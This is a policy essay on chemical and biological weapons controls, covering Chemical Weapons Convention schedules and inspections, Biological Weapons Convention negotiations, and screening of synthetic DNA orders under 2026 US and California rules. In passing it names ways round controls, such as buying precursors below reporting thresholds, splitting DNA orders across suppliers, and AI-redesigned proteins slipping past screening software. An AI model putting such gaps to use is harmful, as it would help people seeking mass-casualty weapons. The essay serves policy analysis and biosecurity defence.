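Unlike Iraq, which had to accept inspections after losing a war, states that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted them by treaty. The Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical or precursor as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also fit that purpose. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, forbids chemicals by their intended use rather than by their names on a list. Inspectors applied a similar test of quantity to Iraq's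 growth media.

Inspectors can't observe intent or visit every plant that handles a toxic chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention uses three lists, called schedules, to set out what governments and firms must declare. The schedules rank chemicals by the danger they pose and by how much lawful industry uses them.

| Category | Examples | What plants declare | Routine inspection | Limits on transfers |
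|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard | Nearly all production, except by laboratories making under 100 g a year | All declared facilities | Only between parties, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, with 30 days' notice |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard | Production, processing or use above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above ten times those amounts | Only between parties since 2000, with minor exceptions |
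| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Production above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes | Sales to non-parties need an end-use certificate |
| Other organic chemicals | Most industrial organic compounds | Production above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Above 200 tonnes | None |

A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. For the other categories, firms report to a national authority, which sends an annual declaration to the OPCW, the Convention's inspectorate. The OPCW chooses plants to inspect and gives 48 hours' notice for Schedule 2 sites and 120 hours for Schedule 3 and other chemical plants. Its inspectors check that the plant's work matches the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The plant can protect trade secrets, for example by covering equipment or papers unrelated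 to the inspection.

The thresholds keep the number of inspections manageable by concentrating on plants that could supply an army, but smaller quantities mostly go unnoticed. A group that wanted a few kilograms of nerve agent could buy enough of a Schedule 3 precursor, such as phosphorus trichloride, while staying far below the reporting threshold. Here too, the police have to stop such groups, using criminal laws that the Convention requires its parties to pass.

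Any party that suspects another of cheating at an undeclared site can demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in that party's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can block it only by a three-quarters vote. These formal powers are close to those that inspectors had in Iraq, but no state requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. A state that requests one has to accuse another government openly and may be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

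The Convention's clearest success is the destruction of declared weapons. Its parties declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. These stocks were large, held by militaries, and reported by their owners, so inspectors could count them and watch them being destroyed. It is harder to judge how well the Convention prevents the diversion of industrial chemicals. A lack of detected cases could mean that inspections deter cheating, that few states want to cheat, or that inspectors miss it.

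### Chlorine

Chlorine was the first chemical weapon used on a large scale, at Ypres in 1915, yet it is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Industry makes tens of millions of tonnes of it a year for water treatment, plastics and many other uses, so requiring declarations for it would produce an enormous number of lawful entries. The Convention's catch-all category for other organic chemicals does not cover chlorine production either, because chlorine is not an organic compound.

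The Convention still forbids using chlorine as a weapon. A waterworks can lawfully keep a cylinder of chlorine, but the cylinder becomes a chemical weapon when someone decides to drop it on a town. In January 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. The Syrian government denied responsibility.

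Investigators had to rely on cylinders, samples, medical evidence and witnesses because they could have learned very little from chlorine purchases. The general purpose criterion gave them a legal standard to apply after the attack, but it didn't help anyone identify an ordinary cylinder as suspicious beforehand. Other parties could use investigators' findings to penalize a state politically, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights after earlier findings that its air force had used sarin and chlorine.

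The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban also covers unlisted chemicals. The parties added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. Using them as weapons was already illegal, but the listing required parties to declare them and limit their transfer.

### Drug precursors as a natural experiment

It is hard to measure how many attacks weapons controls prevent, because attacks are rare and failed attempts are often secret. Chemical controls aimed at illegal drugs are easier to study. Drug makers also need ordinary chemicals, and governments record drug prices, purity and hospital admissions, so researchers can see what happens when the supply of a chemical disappears.

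In 1995 US authorities shut down two suppliers of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, cold-medicine ingredients that illegal laboratories turned into methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia examined the results in *The War on Drugs* (2009). The two firms may have supplied more than half the precursors that US methamphetamine producers used.

The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by about half, and admissions for treatment by about a third. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 percent. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

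The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and drug arrests were close to their earlier levels within about 18 months. Producers had evidently found other sources. One of the most effective supply interventions that researchers have measured therefore had large benefits, but only for about a year.

US states later restricted retail sales of cold medicine, limiting how much a customer could buy and requiring pharmacies to keep it behind the counter. Dobkin, Nicosia and Matthew Weinberg estimated in a 2014 study that these rules cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 percent, but they found no detectable fall in methamphetamine use. Imports from Mexico probably replaced much of the lost production. The rules may still have been worthwhile, because home laboratories cause fires and poison the people living near them.

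The two closures had such a large effect because much of the trade ran through those two firms. Once producers had spread their purchases across more sellers and countries, the authorities had no similar pair of firms to close. Iraq adapted similarly in the 1980s by moving its orders to countries without controls.

Similar controls could work better or worse against weapons makers than against methamphetamine producers, who had an established market, money to pay higher prices and plenty of practice at evading the law. A small group making its first weapon may have none of these, so losing a supplier could delay it for longer or expose it while it looks for another. But someone planning a single attack may need to obtain the ingredients only once, whereas a drug producer needs a steady supply to stay in business.

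## The Biological Weapons Convention: a ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention had a general purpose criterion two decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention did, but it has no schedules, thresholds or inspectors. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. The 1925 Geneva Protocol had banned only the use of biological weapons, so states could still build and store them. By 2022 the Convention had 184 parties, up from 165 in 2011, according to Richard Guthrie of CBW Events.

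### A ban defined by purpose

Article I, quoted in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, contains the treaty's central promise. Parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for disease prevention, protection or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes.

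Article I names no organisms, so it doesn't go out of date. It covers toxins whatever their origin or method of production, so it treats a toxin from an engineered yeast like one from a plant. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that in August 2026 Frederico Meyer of Brazil, who chairs the treaty's current talks, pointed to recent reports that AI had helped design viruses not previously seen in nature. Article I already banned making such a virus for use as a weapon, so the treaty didn't need to be amended.

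Under the same wording, a laboratory may lawfully keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and the treaty sets no amount above which the stock becomes suspicious. Inspectors can cite the word "quantities" when the excess is enormous, as it was with Iraq's growth media. But because bacteria multiply, a state could keep a few vials for permitted research, stay within any plausible limit, and grow a large stock when it wanted one. It could also destroy the stock before a visit and grow it again afterwards. No one can grow plutonium from a small sample, so inspectors can learn far less from a missing vial than from missing nuclear material.

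Article I also does not mention research. James Giordano of the US National Defense University argues in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) that disputes under the treaty have become arguments about interpretation. For example, it is unclear when peaceful work with automated fermentation or high-throughput gene editing becomes preparation for a weapon. In his view, the treaty's language can be used to condemn a malicious product but provides no guidance on the activities that lead up to it.

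### How the protocol failed

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Convention and then built the largest known biological weapons programme, much of it inside nominally civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected another cause, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the plant. Russia did not acknowledge the military's role until 1992.

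In 1994 the parties set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which drafted a legally binding protocol. States would have declared relevant facilities, accepted visits to them, and faced investigations if another party suspected a breach. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations stopped.

American officials argued that inspectors could learn trade secrets from drug and biotechnology firms, and that visits to biodefence laboratories could show an enemy which diseases the country was least prepared for. They feared that the protocol would weaken export controls, as several developing countries wanted. They also doubted that it would catch a determined cheat, who could hide weapons work in an undeclared building or pass it off as lawful research.

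These objections were very hard to satisfy together. Giving inspectors more access could have answered the doubts about detection, but it would have made the worries about secrets worse. This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, in a field where lawful and unlawful work look alike. Other governments also disliked parts of the draft, so it might have failed even with American support.

### What the parties have instead

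Since 1986 the parties have had a system of yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks. A state that files nothing faces no penalty. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, in an essay reprinted in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024), put participation at barely above 50 percent. They also point out that there is no defined process for assessing the declarations or following them up, so a false one could go unchallenged indefinitely.

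The treaty's only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit, which the parties created in 2006 within the UN disarmament office in Geneva. It has three permanent posts and a fourth funded until 2027. The unit organises meetings, collects the declarations and helps states that ask, but it does not investigate anyone. Yassif, Korol and Kane give the Convention's annual budget as $1.5 million.

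A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct. In 2022, Russia became the first state to file an Article VI complaint, about laboratories in Ukraine that had received American support. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained, so the complaint ended without a laboratory inspection.

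### Article III against Article X

Article III forbids parties to transfer biological weapons, or help anyone acquire them, "to any recipient whatsoever". Exporting states infer that they must license sensitive sales, since otherwise they couldn't know what they were helping to build. Article X gives parties a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and requires them to avoid hampering one another's economic development. Many importing states read this as a right to buy, and consider a refused licence a violation of it.

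Much of the dispute concerns the Australia Group, which Australia convened in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons made with imported ingredients. In the early 1990s, the members added lists of biological items, which cover dangerous pathogens and toxins, some of their genetic material, and equipment such as larger fermenters. As in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, each government decides on its own export licences but consults before approving a sale that another member has refused.

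Members see the group as their way of carrying out Article III, while critics see it as a self-selected club that limits trade the treaty promised them, using lists they had no part in writing. Giordano considers the lists an important tool but no substitute for universal obligations, because the group is voluntary and limited in membership. Yassif, Korol and Kane think such controls do little to stop states, many of which have the money and trained people to manage without the imports.

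Both sides of the dispute over export controls can cite agreed language. Six review conferences between 1986 and 2016 stated that parties should not use Article III to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes. The last three also called for effective national export controls, so that transfers go ahead only when the intended use is permitted. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) puts both statements in consecutive paragraphs but does not specify who decides when the exporting government and the recipient disagree about the intended use.

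Nuclear suppliers can partly avoid this dispute by relying on IAEA safeguards. Biological exporters have no comparable inspectorate, so they must guess a buyer's intentions, and a buyer wrongly refused has no recognised way to show that its purposes are peaceful. The lack of verification therefore makes the trade dispute worse. The dispute has also helped block verification, because states that feel denied their Article X rights have less reason to accept new duties.

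### The talks of 2023–2026

The Ninth Review Conference in 2022 created a working group to strengthen the treaty and gave it 60 days of substantive meetings over four years. Its seven topics are international cooperation under Article X, scientific developments, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, assistance to a state that has suffered an attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances.

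The conference also asked the group to recommend two new mechanisms. One would review science and technology and advise the parties. The other would support cooperation under Article X, with a steering group and a trust fund. Delegates have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other, which Guthrie takes as a sign of how closely governments link them politically. Linking them gives states with different priorities a reason to accept both, but a dispute over the fund can then delay the science advice.

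Delegates mark text green when they agree on it in a formal meeting and yellow when they agree informally. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the two colours covered about 60 percent of the draft at the start of the February 2026 session and 75 percent by its end. The support unit counted 93.5 percent by the close of the next session on 21 August.

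That figure measures how much text is agreed, and the hardest disputes may take up only a few lines. States can also withdraw their agreement to any green paragraph if the whole report fails. Delegates had still not settled whether the new bodies must decide everything by consensus, what powers the annual meeting of parties should have, or who may pay into the cooperation fund. In February they were also split over whether every verification measure had to be legally binding.

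On transfers, delegations agreed in August to a paragraph about "restrictions and/or limitations" after rewording it to recall what earlier review conferences had said, but one of its two sub-paragraphs remained open. The United Nations transcript of the closing meeting records a dispute over a single verb. A proposed text said that an advisory group "should" report on cooperation under Article X, but the United States wanted "may" and Iran wanted "will". The verb may have mattered so much because a regular report could become a place to record refused exports.

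The working group needs consensus, so any one state can block agreement. According to Guthrie, the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions were Iran and Russia, while the overwhelming majority broadly supported the draft. In August the United States also held up some passages, including one that would let donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the European Union, contribute to the fund.

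The group will hold its last session on 7–11 December 2026 and report to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie doubts that many states would pay for four more years of similar talks. He has heard individual delegates wonder about moving some of the work to the Geneva Protocol. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so delegates could discuss investigations and science advice there without the argument over trade.

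An agreement in December would not bring inspectors either. The October 2025 draft, which delegates have since revised, proposes another working group to develop verification measures. The group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site visits, investigations and possibly a new international organisation. It would report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032, or to a special conference if the parties called one sooner. The draft would also expand the support unit from four posts to seven.

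### Would inspections help?

Supporters of verification can argue that it would be useful even if inspectors missed some hidden laboratories. A state building an arsenal already has a large operation to hide. If it also had to file declarations and admit visitors, it would have to keep a false account consistent across purchases, staff records and buildings. Iraq failed to keep its account consistent, and figures that didn't match exposed it. A state facing that difficulty might keep its programme small or give it up.

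Inspections could also help innocent states. Paxton's collection cites a study by W. Seth Carus, who found that 44 countries had been suspected of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 18 probably never had a programme and three only considered one. If Carus is right, nearly half the suspicions were mistaken, and such mistakes can push a rival to arm.

The case against inspections is that an inspector may see everything in a laboratory and still not know what it is for. Yassif, Korol and Kane favour much more transparency but accept that even intrusive visits may not show whether weapons work is under way. A clean report could do harm, because a cheating government could cite it when challenged and other governments might relax their intelligence work or their defences. Iraq is also a weak precedent, because it had no choice about accepting inspectors.

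The harm from false assurance depends partly on what inspectors claim. No one can reliably certify that a state is complying with the treaty, but inspectors could report whether a site's equipment and stocks matched its declaration, and governments could weigh that finding alongside their own intelligence. Yassif, Korol and Kane propose a similar system of declarations, visits and assessments that would not produce a confident verdict. Some governments already invite one another to inspect their facilities, and Giordano would build on such visits. But under a voluntary scheme, a state with something to hide can decline a visit, and its refusal would not prove that it had broken the treaty.

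No inspectorate has ever worked under the Convention, so neither supporters nor opponents of inspections can cite a measured detection rate. The October 2025 draft encourages states to run practice inspections with industry, which would provide some evidence. For now, the argument for inspections looks strongest when the target is a large programme like the Soviet or Iraqi one. It is much weaker for a few scientists in a lawful laboratory, and advances in biotechnology may let a state do more of its weapons work at that small scale.

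### Making the weapons less attractive

Even if inspectors can't reliably find a weapons programme and exporters can't cut off its supplies, governments can still try to make states less interested in having one. Yassif, Korol and Kane suggest that a state might want biological weapons because it fears what a rival is doing, wants to be able to attack and deny it, or hopes for a deterrent cheaper than nuclear weapons. Transparency would address the fear. To make deniable attacks less appealing, the three want better ways to trace an outbreak to its source and a credible prospect of punishment.

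The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons if a member state asks. There is no standing team for these investigations, which draw on a roster of experts and laboratories nominated by governments. By the time of the essay, this power had been used three times, always for chemical weapons. In practice, a state must bring strong evidence before an investigation starts, which is difficult when nobody knows whether an outbreak is natural. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the US nonprofit that published Paxton's collection, has therefore proposed a small permanent UN team to assess outbreaks of unknown origin.

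Governments would also have to accept the findings. On 20 October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries called on the Secretary-General to review the existing mechanism, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). Russia had earlier vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW body that identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Yassif, Korol and Kane want penalties that one state cannot block, such as coordinated sanctions. They cite the expulsion of Russian diplomats by at least 27 countries after the Novichok attack in Salisbury. The expulsions showed that a coalition can act without the Security Council, though nobody has brought the attackers to justice.

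Other contributors to the collection want to change how states see the weapons. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that pathogens enhanced to cause a pandemic have no military value, because they would spread back to the attacker. This is persuasive for highly contagious agents, but it doesn't apply to anthrax, which rarely passes between people. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns against trying to deter attackers with biodefences, because these are generally weak and advertising them may only draw attention to that. She would instead stress that the costs of seeking biological weapons outweigh the benefits.

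These proposals rest more on reasoning than on evidence. Paxton concedes that specialists lack a well-grounded explanation of why states pursue or reject biological weapons, so it is hard to know which incentive would change a government's mind. Apocalyptic groups are even harder to influence. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried and failed several times in the 1990s to carry out large biological attacks. Yassif, Korol and Kane would return to restricting materials, equipment and expertise to counter such groups. They and Giordano also see a role for controls on the tools of modern biology, and Giordano includes controls on orders for synthetic DNA.

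## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory orders custom DNA by sending a supplier a file that lists the nucleotides, the chemical letters of the genetic code, in sequence. The supplier can often tell from the file which organism the sequence comes from and what the sequence does, which is far more than a firm selling chlorine or growth media learns from an order.

Synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before shipment. It began as a voluntary industry practice. Researchers built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and within a few years private developers had written screening software for DNA suppliers (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

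### A cheap product with few makers

The 2002 poliovirus experiment cost $300,000, but the same genetic material would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (IFP, 2026). Staff of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, wrote the strategy paper for a US think tank. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so price will deter almost nobody.

Making long DNA with few errors is still difficult, and only about 200 firms sell it in gene-length pieces. China has 33 percent of these firms, the United States 25 percent and the European Union 11 percent. Sentinel Bio staff compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other points where governments might intervene, including the sale of pipettes and biosafety cabinets, and found none as promising. Hobbyists already mix their own bacterial growth medium, so licensing sales of the medium would stop few of them. Sentinel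 Bio funds DNA screening and has an interest in this conclusion, but the contrast with ordinary laboratory supplies is convincing.

AI can design genomes for working viruses, but a supplier still has to make the DNA. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that in August 2026 researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute published AI-designed genomes for 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

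People can get around screening, though. Someone who already has a live pathogen can modify it without ordering a whole genome, so IFP considers pathogen collections about as important to secure as DNA synthesis. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch.

### From order to shipment

Screening software divides each ordered sequence into overlapping windows and compares each window with databases of known sequences. It also compares the protein the DNA would encode, because many different DNA sequences can encode the same protein. The US government's 2024 screening framework set the window at 200 nucleotides.

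The software looks for "sequences of concern". The 2024 framework defined these as stretches of DNA whose best match in the database came from a federally regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. For foreign orders, the regulated items were those on the US export control list, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Screening therefore relies partly on the same kind of list that customs officers use.

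The exception for identical sequences prevents many false alarms, because dangerous bacteria and their harmless relatives share many genes for routine jobs such as copying DNA. The shorter the window, the harder it is to tell which relative a sequence came from. Matches are rarely coincidental, since there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 nucleotides.

Firms and officials have disagreed about how much of the screening to leave to software. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry's main screening group, had a person review all the database matches, while federal guidance relied on the top match alone. The federal method is quicker and gives every firm the same rule, but it can miss a worrying second match. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that US officials acknowledged this criticism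 in 2010 but replied that clear criteria for when a person should take a second look would be difficult to write.

If the software flags an order, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack describes this procedure from inside a synthesis firm in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Reviewers may check a customer's publications, employer and presence on sanctions lists. A vaccine laboratory with a record of influenza work will probably get the influenza gene it orders, but a new company with no laboratory should have to explain why it wants one. If the DNA will pass through a reseller, US guidance recommends checking the final recipient too, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

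The firm then ships the order, refuses it, or reports it to the authorities. It also keeps a record, which could help investigators trace a pathogen after an attack or notice that separate purchases are related.

### Who pays for false alarms

Almost all customers are lawful, so most flagged orders will be false alarms. Screening the sequences costs very little, because free software can check thousands of nucleotides a second. Firms spend more on verifying who the customer is. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

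For a single order of $70 to $210, the human check would cost 7 to 20 percent of the price, and the AI-assisted check less than 2 percent. Returning customers may not need a full check every time, which would lower the average cost. But these figures leave out the cost of delays and of losing customers whose orders are wrongly flagged.

A firm that screens orders pays the whole cost, though everyone benefits if it prevents an attack. Its competitors can skip the checks and take the order. Gammack and other suppliers have therefore asked governments to regulate them. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, but a determined buyer needs to find only one firm outside it or one careless member.

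Screening looks worth the money for society as a whole. A British analysis estimated that each £1 spent on mandatory screening would save £3.50 in pandemic losses, for a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. The result depends on how likely an engineered pandemic is and how many such pandemics screening would prevent, and nobody has good data on either. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

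### What the tests found

In an FBI-approved test, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, as Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the US Senate in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences* (Esvelt, 2024).

The result is strong evidence that voluntary screening could not reliably stop such an order. The suppliers broke no law, because US rules restricted the virus but not fragments of its DNA. The test did not measure how hard it would be to turn the fragments into a working virus, and it predated the current federal rules. IFP says three unpublished studies, which had extensive industry and government involvement, also found screening inadequate. Sentinel Bio staff helped run one and reviewed the other two. Outsiders cannot check those results, because publishing them could reveal which suppliers screen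 poorly.

In October 2025, a study in *Science* reported that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past screening software in computer tests. Screening companies had released fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times.

That study found a weakness in software that looks for resemblance to known threats, but it did not establish that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. In later laboratory work on a few harmless proteins, similar redesigns did not reliably keep their function. A toxin redesigned to escape the software may therefore no longer work, though better design tools could change this. The weakness was repaired quickly because the researchers and the software makers cooperated, but the repair is effective only at suppliers that install it.

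IFP thinks AI-assisted evasion is, for now, a less urgent problem than suppliers that don't screen at all. Some developers are already working on software that predicts what a sequence would do, whether or not it resembles a known threat.

### How many suppliers must screen?

The Sentinel Bio staff aim, by 2030, to have more than 80 percent of suppliers screening orders and 90 percent of suppliers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They base the 80 percent target partly on a model they built with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande. In the model, a buyer refused by one supplier may give up, be arrested or try another.

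A simplified version shows why refusals alone are not enough. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, e the chance that a screening supplier catches a dangerous order, and r the chance that a caught buyer is arrested or gives up. A buyer who picks suppliers at random gets the DNA on the first attempt with probability 1 − ce. If caught, the buyer carries on with probability 1 − r and faces the same odds again. The chance of eventually succeeding is

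P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

With e at 90 percent, it works out as follows. The values of r are purely illustrative.

| Suppliers that screen | Refusals have no consequences (r = 0) | Half of caught buyers stop (r = 50%) | Most caught buyers stop (r = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 100 percent succeed | 90 percent | 84 percent |
| 50 percent | 100 percent | 71 percent | 58 percent |
| 80 percent | 100 percent | 44 percent | 30 percent |
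| 100 percent | 100 percent | 18 percent | 11 percent |

If nothing happens to buyers after a refusal, those who keep trying will eventually succeed. Reporting suspicious orders to the police is therefore at least as important as refusing them. Each additional supplier that screens also adds more benefit once most of the others do, which agrees with IFP's finding that patchy coverage achieves almost nothing and that the benefit rises quickly above 50 to 60 percent.

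The simplified model leaves out people who never place an order because they fear being caught, so it may understate the value of screening. It also assumes that buyers cannot tell which suppliers screen. If they can, they go straight to one that doesn't. The Sentinel Bio staff therefore oppose public lists of suppliers that screen. Without such lists, they argue, buyers would be unsure which suppliers to avoid, much as car thieves are unsure which cars have a hidden tracking device. Car theft fell sharply in some US cities even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had the device. The comparison is a little awkward, since their own model suggests that 2 percent coverage would be useless for DNA. Car thieves, like methamphetamine producers, also have to take the risk repeatedly, unlike a one-time attacker.

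### Split orders, trade secrets and benchtop machines

Under the 2024 US framework, suppliers were asked to look for short pieces that the same customer could join into a sequence of concern, including pieces ordered at different times. This does not help if the customer splits the purchase among several suppliers, because each supplier can review only the orders it receives, which look harmless on their own.

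Suppliers would have to pool some of their records to catch this. Work on an industry clearinghouse has begun, and the US research organisation MITRE has written a report on the idea. A shared system could also cut the cost of checks by letting customers prove their identity once and use the same credential with every supplier. The main obstacle is confidentiality. A biotechnology firm's orders can reveal what it plans to develop, so it has good reason to object to a database that competitors or hackers might get into.

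The list of dangerous sequences is sensitive too, because it could guide someone looking for a weapon. Privacy-preserving screening uses cryptography to protect both the list and the customer's order. The supplier encodes each fragment, and a screening service compares the result with an encoded list of hazards without being able to read the order. The supplier learns only whether there is a match. According to IFP, SecureDNA, a free system of this kind, can check fragments as short as 30 nucleotides with few false alarms.

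This eases Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between verification and secrecy, much as the sensor at the missile plant did. But the system cannot show why the customer wants the sequence, so someone still has to ask.

Short DNA fragments are harder to govern than genes because up to five times as many firms make them and each fragment contains less information. Monrad and two colleagues at Sentinel Bio conclude in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that screening gene-length DNA is no longer sufficient on its own, because of new methods for assembling genomes from short fragments. They say they would shift their effort elsewhere if screening proved less robust than they had hoped.

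A benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, removes the need for an outside supplier. Few laboratories have one, and today's machines make shorter and less accurate DNA than specialist firms do, but their output is getting longer. Manufacturers could build in software that blocks a job until a screening service has approved it. Cryptography could make this possible even on a machine with no internet connection. Installing the software before machines are sold is much easier than recalling thousands of them later. As far as Monrad and colleagues know, nobody works full-time on the problem.

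### The law in late 2026

The US government first made screening a condition of federal research money through a 2024 framework, which told funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from firms that screened. Firms declared their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline by 15 months.

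The old text still had a stricter phase due on 13 October 2026. The minimum length for screening would fall from 200 to 50 nucleotides, and suppliers would have to recognise sequences with dangerous functions, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared less than two weeks before that date.

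The White House issued the replacement on 5 November. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets out its main requirements:

- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency.
- They must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
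- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years.

NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with mock orders, so checking compliance will no longer depend on suppliers' own statements. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

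The policy still applies only to people and institutions that take federal research money. A supplier with both public and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to start. Esvelt also worries about fragments below the 50-nucleotide minimum (quoted in Wang [王], 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the policy). Gronvall notes that laboratories can keep the benchtop machines they already own, because the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks. NIST's new duties depend on funding that Congress has not guaranteed.

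Only legislation can extend screening to orders from private buyers nationwide. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by all suppliers selling to US customers. It would also subject suppliers to audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined US DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening in an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by FAI. By mid-November, neither S. 3741 nor a related House bill, H.R. 10197, had become law. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI wants the next Congress to pass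 a combined version.

California has moved faster, and Governor Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026. Five years earlier he had vetoed a screening bill, partly because he doubted the value of a patchwork of state and federal rules. The law covers anyone who makes synthetic DNA or benchtop DNA synthesizers in California or sells them to customers there, whether or not the buyer has federal funding. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $5,000 a day.

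The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), requires firms to follow the federal framework as it stood in September 2024. Later versions don't apply unless the legislature amends the law, and the federal government replaced the framework five weeks after Newsom signed. California will also wait until 13 October 2027 to enforce the stricter provisions that were due in 2026, so its minimum length for screening stays at 200 nucleotides until then. Firms must also post a declaration of compliance on a public website, which helps honest customers but may also show dishonest ones which firms to avoid.

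| Jurisdiction | Main rule | Status | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal policy | Verified screening of orders of 50 nucleotides or more | Issued November 2026, full force October 2027 | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and their suppliers |
| United States, S. 3741 | Mandatory screening with audits | Pending in Congress | All suppliers selling to US customers |
| California, AB 1864 | The 2024 federal framework, made compulsory | Signed September 2026 | Makers in the state and sellers to its customers |
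| European Union, Biotech Act | Screening provisions within a wider biotechnology law | Proposed | Suppliers in the EU market |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Voluntary; government has made a mandate a priority | Suppliers and users |
| China | Biosecurity Law of 2021 | In force, but with no specific duty to screen DNA orders | Biotechnology research generally |

The EU proposal would mostly loosen biotechnology regulation, with DNA screening as an exception. New Zealand has also introduced screening legislation. Among countries still without a mandate, China matters most because it has the largest share of suppliers. Some Chinese firms belong to the consortium, and IFP says the leading ones have taken significant steps, but it expects further progress to require sustained work with China's government and industry.

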